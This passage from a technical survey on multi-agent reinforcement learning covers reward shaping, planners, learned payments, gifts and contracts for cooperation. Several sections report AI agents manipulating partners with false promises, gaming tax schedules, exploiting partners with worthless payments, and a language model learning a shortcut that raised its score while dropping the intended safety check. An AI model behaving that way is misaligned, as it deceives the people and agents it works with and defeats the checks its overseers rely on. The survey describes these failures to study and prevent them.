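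In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the penalties leave mutual cooperation at 3 and mutual defection at 1. A lone defector gets 4 − 4β, which is less than 3 when β is above one quarter, so guilt can make mutual cooperation stable. But a lone cooperator gets −4α, which is always less than 1, so mutual defection stays stable too. The game has become a Stag Hunt. An agent does better to cooperate only if its partner cooperates with a probability above

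(1 + 4α) / (4α + 4β).

With β = ½ and no envy, this threshold is one half. Adding an envy weight of 1 raises it to five sixths, so envy alone makes cooperation harder.

Envy can help when agents can punish each other. Suppose they can also fire the beam from Cleanup and Harvest, which subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the user's. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these weights, a cooperator that has just earned 0 against a defector's 4 has a shaped reward of −20. If it fires, the actual rewards become −1 and −46, and its shaped reward rises to −3.25. It therefore learns to fire, and its partner learns that defecting leads to punishment.

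In the full games, agents earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues had each agent compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The two penalties worked in different games:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Groups of five guilty agents cooperated, with two of them doing most of the cleaning | A small improvement when all five agents were guilty |
| Envy | No benefit | A large improvement, even with one envious agent out of five |

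In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others. Fines discourage other behaviour but don't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, cooperation means leaving apples alone. Guilt is a noisy guide to that, because who is ahead depends on a layout of apples that keeps changing, whereas a fine can follow overharvesting immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared.

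Both remedies have drawbacks. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, so guilt worked in Cleanup only when the whole group had it. In Harvest, the group lost a large part of its reward to fines. Fines can also provoke more fines. In the example above, a fined defector that is also envious does better to fire back, which leaves the two agents at −47 and −51 and reduces their joint reward from 4 to −98 after two shots.

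### Rewarding influence

Both kinds of shaping above require agents to see one another's rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by giving an agent a bonus for changing what the others do. The calculation is counterfactual, which means that it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise:

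1. Predict how likely the partner is to take each action, given what the agent just did.
2. Repeat the prediction for the other actions that the agent could have taken.
3. Average these predictions, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each action. The result is the partner's expected behaviour if it ignored the agent.
4. Measure how far the first prediction is from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/p̄), where p is the first prediction and p̄ the average.

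Suppose the partner moves second in a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating 90% of the time after the agent cooperates and 10% after the agent defects. If the agent cooperates half the time, the average prediction is a 50% chance that the partner cooperates, and the agent's bonus for cooperating is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Defecting earns the same bonus, because it changes the partner's behaviour just as much.

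The bonus can favour defection. If the agent cooperates 90% of the time, the average prediction is 82%. Cooperating then earns a bonus of only 0.03, while defecting earns 1.24 because it is unexpected. With this partner, cooperating brings an actual reward of 2.7 and defecting brings 1.3. The agent would do better to defect if the bonus were weighted above about 1.15.

Whether influence leads to cooperation therefore has to be found out by experiment. Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents and compared their total rewards with those that Hughes and colleagues had reported for inequity aversion:

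| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version did better than ordinary learning, but only three of the six results beat inequity aversion. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the bonus moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movements showed the others whether apples had grown outside their view.

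An agent could also earn the bonus by manipulating its partner. If the partner is a conditional cooperator, a false promise that persuades it to cooperate changes its action as much as a true one would. Jaques and colleagues accept that agents might influence one another's actions in uncooperative ways, but argue that messages are safer because a listener that learns from its own reward can ignore messages that don't help it. In their experiments, the more messages influenced an agent, the more it tended to earn, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

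They add that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, since a liar would then lose its influence. It also depends on listeners that keep learning, unlike the teammates that Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent misled.

### Sharing rewards

The reward sharing that Willis and colleagues used to measure self-interest can also serve as a remedy. With two agents, having each keep a share s of its own reward and give the rest to its partner has the same effect on learning as having each add its partner's reward to its own with a weight of w = (1 − s)/s.

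The two methods differ in what a cooperator receives. With s = 0.7, a lone defector keeps 2.8 of its 4 and the cooperator gets 1.2. Cooperating then earns more than defecting whether the other agent cooperates (3 instead of 2.8) or defects (1.2 instead of 1). If the transfers are real and not just part of the training signal, they partly compensate an exploited cooperator.

When agents may give different shares to different partners, Willis and colleagues find the smallest sufficient transfers with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under a list of constraints. It maximises the smallest share that any agent keeps while ensuring that no agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do. In one irregular game with three agents, each could keep 48.7% of its reward, compared with 36.4% under equal sharing. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of agents.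 Solving a game with 17 agents took 86 seconds on a laptop, and each extra agent roughly tripled the time.

Sharing rewards doesn't determine which agents should cooperate. Willis and colleagues describe a game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two of three agents cooperate. Equal sharing can make all three of these arrangements stable, but the agents must still coordinate on one. If they decide in advance who will defect, tailored reward transfers can make that arrangement dominant, but each agent then keeps only 3/11 of its own reward.

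Giving every agent the group's average reward causes two problems. First, an agent that does nothing still receives the average, and its clumsy first attempts to help may lower that average, so it can learn to stay idle. Second, each agent's reward now includes everyone else's luck, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what its own actions contributed. If five agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, their sum has five times the variance of a single agent's reward, so an agent needs about five times as many episodes to detect an effect of a given size.

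Willis and colleagues' experiments with seven agents fit this account. In Clean Up, average total reward was 4,613 when agents kept 25% of their reward, and about 4,300 when they kept 22% or 18%. Those differences were not statistically significant, but one of the five training runs became unstable when agents kept very little. In Commons Harvest, agents that shared everything equally collected less together than a single agent could have collected alone, so all seven would have been better off if six of them had collected nothing.

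A group can also earn a high total reward while some of its agents earn nothing. Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value the others' rewards as well as their own, but in every Cleanup result with a total above 20, at least one agent earned nothing. Agents can specialise without this happening if they share rewards. After Willis and colleagues introduced sharing in Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples, but it received a share of what the others earned.

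### Combining altruism with fairness

An altruistic agent can end up exploited, and agents that care only about fairness can get stuck in mutual defection. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two motives in one formula:

u = (a·r₁^ρ + (1 − a)·r₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here a is the weight on the agent's own reward. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. As ρ falls, the result depends more on the smaller reward, so unequal outcomes get a lower value.

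In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 0.3 and ρ = 1, a lone cooperator's shaped reward is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. It would get only 1 from mutual defection, so it lets itself be exploited. With ρ = 0.2, the value Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, a lone cooperator gets only 0.7⁵ × 4 ≈ 0.67 and would do better by defecting. Mutual defection is then stable again, but it is easy to escape because cooperating is better whenever the partner cooperates more than about 10% of the time.

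Wei and colleagues applied the formula to the agents' future rewards and trained pairs on a hard version of Cleanup, in which each attempt to clean failed half the time. Both agents cleaned regularly in 9 of 10 runs with the combined formula, compared with 2 of 10 with inequity aversion. When agents maximised their joint reward, one did all the cleaning in every run, and the pair's reward was 42% lower than with the combined formula. In the normal version, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs with the combined formula and in 3 of 10 with inequity aversion. That difference could easily be due to chance.

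Lower values of a generally increased the amount of cleaning, although at very low values one agent did most of it. Lower values of ρ left the amount of cleaning about the same but divided the work and the rewards more equally. The main results come from groups of two, so they don't show how well the formula would work in larger groups.

### When agents cannot see one another's rewards

Agents from different companies may not have access to one another's rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it observed and did. The agent applied this model to the others' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. These estimates replaced the true rewards in formulas for altruism and inequity aversion. The method still requires access to the others' observations and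 actions during training.

Mohamed and colleagues tested it in three games, with eight runs of each final version. In Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose 1 unit of reward to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Selfish learners never pulled it. The best agents using estimates reached the maximum total of 17, but the same agents pulled the lever every time. Giving each agent a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes spread the lever-pulling among them, but the group then earned only about a quarter of the maximum.

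In Clean Up with five agents, the estimates led to a fairer result than the true rewards:

| | Altruism with true rewards | Inequity aversion with estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 1,530 | About 12% less |
| Reward of the poorest agent | 0 | Close to the average |
| Division of cleaning | Two agents did 96% | About a fifth each |
| Nash welfare | 70 | 270 |

Nash welfare is a kind of average that falls sharply if any agent gets very little. The comparison changes both the formula and the source of the rewards, so the estimates alone don't explain the difference. The version with estimates also counted the future reward that an agent would expect in another's position. This matters in Clean Up because, judged by current reward alone, an agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. With the true rewards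 and a strong guilt penalty, agents stopped eating altogether.

Estimated rewards worked less well in Commons Harvest. Altruistic agents that used them collected twice as much as selfish learners. Those with access to the true rewards collected even more, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent. Inequity-averse agents with access to the true rewards almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their average total was −1,935.

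Inequity aversion based on estimates also broke down when agents could see only part of the map. Mohamed and colleagues traced this to the forecasts of future reward, which made agents react to gaps that did not exist. Altruistic agents held up better when the estimates affected only how strongly each action was reinforced, not the reward itself.

### Penalties for separate failures

Changing a reward to prevent one failure can make another worse, as when Anthropic dropped its business training and Opus 4.8 lied less but fell for more scams. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, therefore gave language-model agents three separate penalties:

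J = u − λₑe − λ꜀c − λₓx.

Here u is the agent's payoff with cooperative partners, and e is how much adversaries gain by exploiting the agent. c measures collusion with partners that invite it, and x measures harm outside the interaction, such as lost social welfare. The weights vary by game. They were 2.4, 1.0 and 1.8 for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the last two were zero for a zero-sum poker game.

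The first penalty can distinguish an exploited altruist from a conditional cooperator. Over eight rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperates gives a constant defector a total payoff of 32, 8 more than the 24 the defector would get from mutual cooperation. Tit-for-Tat gives it 4 once and 1 seven times, or 11 in total, so the defector gains nothing by exploiting it. Both agents earn 24 with a cooperative partner, so payoff alone would not distinguish them.

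In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, training reduced the adversaries' advantage over a small Qwen model from 5.00 to 1.25 and raised the model's payoff per round from 1.64 to 2.38. It did not make a Gemma model harder to exploit than it was originally. In a negotiation game, Gemma first learned to imitate expert play, which raised the adversaries' advantage from 0.06 to 6.03. Further training with the penalties cut this advantage to 0.14 and left Gemma's payoff 81% above its original level.

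The penalties may not have caused these gains. The training method compares several attempts at a game and reinforces those that score above their average. If two attempts earn 3 and 1, subtracting a penalty of 2 from both leaves each as far from the average as before, so the penalty doesn't affect what the agent learns. Arumugam and colleagues explain this problem and say they avoid it by calculating exploitability separately for each attempt. But their published algorithm subtracts the same penalty from every attempt, so it would cancel out. They also don't report results for the same training without penalties. A designer who wants to use this method should run that comparison first.

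### Choosing weights and recognising failure

In a small game, the payoff matrix gives the smallest weight that works, and a designer can add a margin for noise. In a larger environment, the self-interest level measured earlier is a starting point. Willis and colleagues trained one agent alone and then gradually added others, so that the agents learned the task before sharing was introduced. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four did well without sharing, but groups of five to seven stripped the map of apples. Small groups may therefore need no reward shaping.

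The best weight also depends on what the designer measures. Mohamed and colleagues found that in Clean Up, a method that used true rewards had a higher total, but one that used estimates had higher Nash welfare. They chose their settings on one set of training runs and evaluated them on another, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

Another option is to estimate the weight of a guilt penalty from human behaviour. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well. They estimated how much more a partner's loss lowered participants' happiness when the participants had made the choice themselves, which gave a guilt weight of 1.118. They then trained agents on a similar task, with a penalty equal to this weight times the partner's shortfall after a risky choice. When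 choosing for themselves and a partner, people took the safe option 48.4% of the time. Agents trained with the estimated weight did so 45.9% of the time, compared with 39.8% for agents with a weight of 1 and 10.1% for agents with a weight of 0.

The close match is weak support for the weight. The estimate's standard error was 7.39, so the data are compatible with anything from a large negative weight to a large positive one. Mehta and Shah also trained only once with each weight. The estimate is in points of happiness per outcome, while the penalty multiplies an amount of money, so there is no reason to expect the same number to suit both. The task was not a social dilemma. Matching people is a different goal from raising social welfare, which was highest with no guilt.

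Whatever the weights, a designer should judge the result by the agents' actual rewards and include tests against a partner that always defects. The most common failures have recognisable signs:

| Sign | Likely failure | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The total is high, but some agents earn almost nothing | Exploited altruists | Add a fairness term, or make real transfers to the agents that do the work |
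| Agents eat plenty of apples, but fines consume the reward | A punishment spiral | Lower the envy weight, or give it to fewer agents |
| Some or all agents stop collecting rewards | Idle agents | Lower the guilt weight, or let agents keep more of their own reward |
| Results are good midway through training and poor at the end | Overtraining | Save versions along the way and test each one |

The last of these happened to the Qwen model in poker. Adversaries had no advantage over it at step 75, but by the end of training their advantage was 0.85, higher than the 0.71 they had against the untrained model.

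## Paying agents to cooperate

Reward shaping requires a designer who can rewrite every agent's reward function. Agents that belong to different owners will usually stay selfish, so someone has to give them an incentive to cooperate. The incentive can come from a planner, which is an outside agent that hands out rewards and penalties, or from payments between the agents themselves.

### Rewards, fines and transfers

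In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 whatever its partner does. If a planner pays b for each cooperative act, cooperating instead changes the agent's reward by b − 1, so any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. With a payment of 1.1, two independent learners end up cooperating, and the planner then pays 2.2 every round. The agents' joint reward rises from 2 to 6, so a planner that could collect enough of this gain would cover its payments.

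A fine of 1.1 for each defection changes the slope by the same amount as a reward of 1.1 for each cooperation. When both agents cooperate a quarter of the time, the planner would pay out 0.55 a round in rewards or collect 1.65 in fines. When they cooperate 95% of the time, it would pay out 2.09 or collect 0.11. Once nobody defects, nobody pays the fine, but the planner has to keep it in place because without it the slope returns to −1.

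The fine costs cooperating agents nothing only if the planner can tell cooperation from defection. Suppose the fine is f and the planner mistakes one for the other with probability e. A defector then expects to pay f(1 − e) and a cooperator fe, so the fine deters defection only if f(1 − 2e) > 1. If one judgement in ten is wrong, the fine must exceed 1.25, and two agents that always cooperate lose a combined average of more than 0.25 a round.

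The planner can also move reward from one agent to the other. If it takes x from a lone defector and gives it to the cooperator, the defector keeps 4 − x and the cooperator gets x. Cooperation is dominant when x is above 1. The planner moves nothing when both agents cooperate.

### A planner that predicts learning

A planner that doesn't know the right payments has to learn them. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, point out why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this. Social welfare is the sum of the agents' original rewards, so a payment doesn't change it directly. Welfare rises only after the agents have learned from the payment. Their planner therefore looks one learning step ahead:

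1. Observe the agents' moves and add a reward or penalty to each agent's payoff.
2. Predict how each agent will change its policy. An agent that learns by gradient ascent moves in proportion to the slope of its total reward, including the payment.
3. Multiply each predicted change by the slope of social welfare in that agent's policy, and add up the results. This predicts the change in welfare.
4. Adjust the payments in the direction that improves the prediction, allowing for a small cost of making them.
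5. Let the agents learn, then repeat.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the joint reward is 2 + 2p + 2q, so its slope is 2 in both p and q. If each agent's step is 0.1 times the slope of its own reward in its own policy, a payment of b for cooperating changes both p and q by 0.1(b − 1). The planner predicts that this changes welfare by 0.4(b − 1). With no payment it predicts a loss of 0.4, and with a payment of 2 it predicts a gain of 0.4, so it learns to pay more.

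Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on this Prisoner's Dilemma and on versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt whose payoffs differ slightly from those used earlier. The agents began by cooperating a quarter of the time and played 4,000 episodes. The table gives the average probability, over ten runs, that both agents cooperated.

| Game | Without the planner | With the planner | 4,000 episodes after switching it off |
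|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Full cooperation continued after the planner was removed only in the Stag Hunt, the one game of the three without greed, so the other two games still needed the planner. The planner was least useful in Chicken, where the agents earned 5.44 of a possible 6 without it.

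In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once that became cheaper. Its payments fell towards zero as defection became rare.

When the planner could only move reward between agents, cooperation fell to 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2% in the Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that this is because transfers can't make mutual cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less attractive. But a transfer of more than 1 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator makes cooperation dominant in both games, so the planner may have failed to find such a transfer. The spread of the Stag Hunt results fits this explanation, since seven nearly perfect runs and three complete failures would produce it.

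These results also rely on the planner having exact information about how the agents' policies affect their rewards. When the planner had to estimate this from play, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. Agents may also have reasons to hide how they learn.

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) describes a planner that sets incentives at the start of each "season", observes a noisy record of what the agents did, and uses it to choose the next season's incentives. The planner doesn't need to predict individual learning steps, but the method assumes that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium every season.

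### Agents that learn to pay each other

Agents can also pay each other to cooperate, without a planner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 3 when its partner cooperates, and the partner will cooperate for any payment above 1. Suppose each agent pays the other 1.5 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each keeps 3, while a lone defector gets 2.5. A lone cooperator gets 1.5, while two defectors get 1 each, so cooperation is dominant.

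Such payments are hard to learn because the payer bears the cost immediately, while the partner may change its behaviour only many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, address this with an algorithm called LIO. Besides its ordinary policy, each LIO agent has an incentive function, a neural network that sees the other agents' actions and decides how much to reward each of them. Training repeats four steps:

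1. The agents play an episode, and each adds the incentives it receives to its own reward.
2. Each agent updates its policy.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent works out how its incentives changed the others' policies and how those changes affected its own reward from the environment. It adjusts its incentive function to increase that reward, minus the cost of the incentives it gave in the first episode.

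Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a two-agent version of Escape Room, where only one agent has to pull the lever, LIO agents came close to the maximum total of 9. Ordinary learners with an extra action for giving rewards sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs. In a small version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected more than inequity-averse agents did.

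At several points in training, the agent that gave incentives rewarded its partner much more for cleaning successfully than for firing the cleaning beam and missing, but after 40,000 episodes it rewarded misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had forgotten the difference because its partner rarely missed by then. Results from the Escape Room indicate that agents can keep their incentives accurate if they continue to explore.

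Learned payments can also stop working when the size of the rewards changes. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is ten times larger, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a payment must exceed 10 instead of 1 to work. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that LIO agents cooperated under the original payoffs but not after such a change.

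Their alternative, DRIVE, bases payments on differences between rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

Suppose a lone defector reports a reward of 4 to a cooperator whose rewards have averaged 0. The difference is −4, so the defector's shaped reward falls to 0 and the cooperator's rises to 4. Cooperating then beats defecting by 3 whatever the partner does, and multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change which action is better. Altmann and colleagues report that DRIVE agents also maintained cooperation in more complex games with changing rewards. But the method depends on truthful reports, since a defector that reported 0 would keep its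 4.

### Gifts

The simplest payment is a gift, which an agent makes by choosing an extra action. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried three kinds of gift in a ten-agent version of Harvest. In one, the giver lost what it gave. In the other two, agents gave from a fixed budget or from one that grew as they collected apples. Agents with a budget stripped the map of apples for about 2,000 episodes, just as agents that couldn't give gifts did. Agents that lost what they gave largely avoided this collapse.

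Generosity was probably not the main reason. The training method made agents try random actions, including gifts, but they lost reward by giving only if another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup suggest that agents therefore learned early to remove others with the beam. They could already aim well when apples became scarce and removing others became useful, as it had for Perolat and colleagues' agents. The agents also held back from picking isolated apples for a while, even when the researchers disabled both the beam and the gifts. Eventually, all the agents almost stopped giving.

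Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) proved in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that in a single-round game, an agent does better to keep its gift whatever the others do. Gifts therefore don't change the game's equilibria and can't make cooperation stable in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike these gifts, LIO's payments depend on what the recipient does.

Gifts can still affect which equilibrium agents reach. Wang and colleagues trained agents 1,024 times on each of several Stag Hunts, in which each agent got 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging.

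| Payoff for hunting alone | Runs ending in joint hunting, without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when agents lost a lot by hunting alone, but about four runs in five still failed. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts making hunting less risky. In a single round, however, an agent receives its partner's gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift can't change which choice earns more. It seems to help by changing the course of learning.

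### Do language-model agents respond to payments?

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether payments influence language models as the theory predicts. An agent could earn 0.35 by answering a question about its own case. Alternatively, it could pay a fee k to find out which option in another agent's case was unsafe and then post a warning. In one experiment, the partner followed a script, so paying the fee guaranteed that the team succeeded. Success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of it. An agent interested only in its own reward should therefore pay the fee when

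α > 0.35 + k.

With a fee of 0.10, for example, its share must be above 45%. Malenfant tested nine fees and found that, on average, GPT-5.6 Sol switched to paying within 1.3 percentage points of the predicted share, Nemotron-3 Ultra within 2.4, and Claude Opus 4.8 within 3.0. Sol never paid the fee when its share was 5 points below the required level and always paid when it was 5 points above.

Claude Fable 5 paid the fee in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own reward, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both models understood the payoffs perfectly, and in their explanations they sometimes prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. But in the full game, where its partner did not follow a script, Fable 5 paid a fee of 0.15 in only 5.6% of episodes. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that is generous in one setting will cooperate without payments in another.

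### Gaming the payments

Agents that respond to incentives as predicted may still collect them in ways the designer did not intend. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) studied this in a simulated economy where agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. A planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and divides the revenue equally. The planner and the agents all learn, so each keeps changing the problem the others face. To keep training stable, Zheng and colleagues phased in taxes and the penalty for working, and exposed the agents to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

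With four agents, the learned taxes scored over 8% higher than taxes from a standard economic formula on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer agents. When the planner instead maximised equality multiplied by productivity, the improvement was over 12%. With ten agents, the gains were about 2% and 8.6% respectively.

High earners also learned to pay less tax by moving income from one year to another. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax. If it earns all 200 in one year, it pays only 60. If the rates were reversed, it would pay 20 by spreading its income evenly and 60 by earning it all in one year. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues saw no such behaviour under a version of the progressive American tax schedule, in which rates rise with income.

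The learned schedule left room for this trick because its rates were lower for incomes from 160 to 510 coins than for those from 39 to 160. It still produced more welfare than the progressive one, so preventing all gaming may not be the best aim. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such rankings depend on how welfare is measured and on agents responding only in ways the model includes. If agents could hide income, for example, a different schedule might be best.

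Rewarding a result can also teach a model a shortcut in place of the behaviour the designer wanted. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite a model's instructions so that its team would score higher. Muse Spark 1.1's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of cases in which it paid to find the unsafe option fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training cases, the unsafe option was always the one that looked most valuable, so the model could avoid it without paying to find it. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when the least valuable option was the unsafe one.

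Malenfant's remedy is to reward agents for what their questions contribute. The method creates pairs of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, replays each case with and without the question, and bases the reward on the difference in results. With this reward, Muse Spark 1.1 and Opus 4.8 kept asking questions and succeeded under all three arrangements.

Designers could also look for loopholes before training begins. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6.1 Sol writes reward functions for teams of learning agents. The experiment compares two setups that differ only in whether the model has guidance and tools for investigating incentive failures.

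### Paying an agent to act against its own interest

Agents can use payments to exploit one another. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate while it defected. With the payoffs used here and a payment of 1.1, the payer would get 2.9 and its partner 1.1. The partner would do slightly better than under mutual defection but much worse than under mutual cooperation.

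This assumes that the partner can use what it receives. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) notes that LIO's payments do not come out of the giver's own reward. If a payment is only a number that the partner adds to its training signal, the partner's actual reward for cooperating is 0, less than the 1 it would get by defecting. The payer has then trained the partner to act against its own interest. This need not involve deception as defined earlier, because a payment can change what an agent learns without giving it a false belief.

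*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in Harvest where an agent with unlimited rewards to give could pay the others to explore less of the map and then keep most of the apples for itself. Chelărescu is also concerned that a planner may not be benevolent and that the agents may be unable to refuse its payments. Competition between planners might encourage better predictions, but planners might also deceive the agents that choose between them.

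One defence is to let agents reject payments from givers with a bad reputation. LIO agents can't refuse a payment, but Yang and colleagues suggest that more capable agents might accept only some. Reputation requires agents to recognise one another. Lupu and Precup avoided this in their experiments because learning a separate policy for every other agent becomes impractical in large groups. Contracts can also restrict payments to agents that behave as agreed.

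Agents could also punish anyone who gains an unfair advantage, but Chelărescu points out that they would first have to know whether the advantage came from deception. Testing agents with tempting opportunities might expose some manipulators. Chelărescu considers this highly unethical and suggests looking for signs of deception in an agent's messages instead.

A designer can detect some exploitation by recording payments separately from what each agent actually earns, then turning off payments and letting the agents learn again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if two agents had been paying each other to cooperate, their earnings would fall from 3 each to 1 each. If a defector had been using worthless payments to train the other agent to cooperate, that agent's earnings would rise from 0 to 1.

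## Contracts, mediators and punishment

An agent that pays others to cooperate can change or withdraw its payments at any time. Agents can rely on one another more if they agree on the payments before acting and can't back out afterwards. They can also hand their decisions to a third party, or punish defectors without any formal agreement.

### An agreement that makes defectors pay

Suppose the two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which whoever defects pays the other 1.5. A lone defector then keeps 2.5 and its partner gets 1.5, just as when the agents paid each other 1.5 for cooperating. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant, and neither agent pays when both cooperate. Selfish agents have good reason to sign, because each can expect 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

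Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, extended this idea to games with many steps. They add two stages before the original game, which together with it form an augmented game:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which specifies how reward will move between the agents depending on the state of the game and what each agent does. It can also include a payment on signing.
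2. The agents accept or reject the contract. A single rejection cancels it.
3. The agents play the original game, with the contract's transfers added to their rewards if they all accepted it.

These contracts leave agents free to take any action, which makes them more useful than contracts that bind an agent to a particular action. In Cleanup, a selfish agent would not promise to clean the river for nothing, but it may sign a contract that pays it for each piece of waste it removes.

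Christoffersen and colleagues proved that the agents maximise their total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the augmented game. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, so agents can't rely on threats that they would not carry out. In the proof, the other agents reject any contract that leaves them with less than they would earn without one. The proposer keeps everything above that amount, so it does best by making the total as large as possible.

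This also means that the proposer takes the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner gets 1 without a contract, and mutual cooperation produces a total of 6. The proposer can demand a signing fee of 2, which leaves it with 5 and its partner with 1. A designer can limit the transfers to make the result fairer, but the limit may also rule out contracts that the group needs.

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

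- Every agent observes the full state of the game.
- Only one agent proposes contracts. If several can, one may use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting another's, and the total may then fall short of the maximum.
- Contracts can be as detailed, and their payments as large, as the situation requires. If the next state always reveals who deviated, the contract doesn't need to refer to actions.
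- Nobody can break a contract, because it changes the agents' rewards directly.

The experiments used much simpler contracts, in which the agents agreed on a single number. In Harvest, an agent that ate an apple with fewer than four more nearby paid the others up to 10. In Cleanup, an agent received up to 0.2 from the others for each piece of waste it removed. A third game, Emergency Merge, put an ambulance behind a line of cars. The ambulance lost 100 for every step of delay and each car lost 1, so the ambulance could offer to pay the cars to let it through.

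Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents. Standard reinforcement learning on the augmented game was enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it did badly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. They suggest that the agents settled on contracts before learning how to play under them. Their method, MOCA, separates the two tasks. For the first 90% of training, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts. MOCA then freezes how they play and trains them only to propose and accept contracts.

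With MOCA, agents in Cleanup, Harvest and Emergency Merge earned at least as much in total as a single controller trained to direct all of them. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where agents trained separately and without contracts did best. The map was large enough for two agents to avoid each other, so there was little conflict to resolve. Matching the controller doesn't prove that the agents reached the maximum, because the controller may fall short of it too. The number of action combinations it has to choose among grows exponentially with the number of agents.

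Christoffersen and colleagues also wrote the form of each contract by hand. Writing the contract for Cleanup required knowing that apples depend on a clean river.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

Some agents can't transfer reward to one another. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an alternative, a mediator that acts for any agent that delegates its decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. The first agent's rewards are:

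| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent delegates | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent cooperates | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 4 | 1 |

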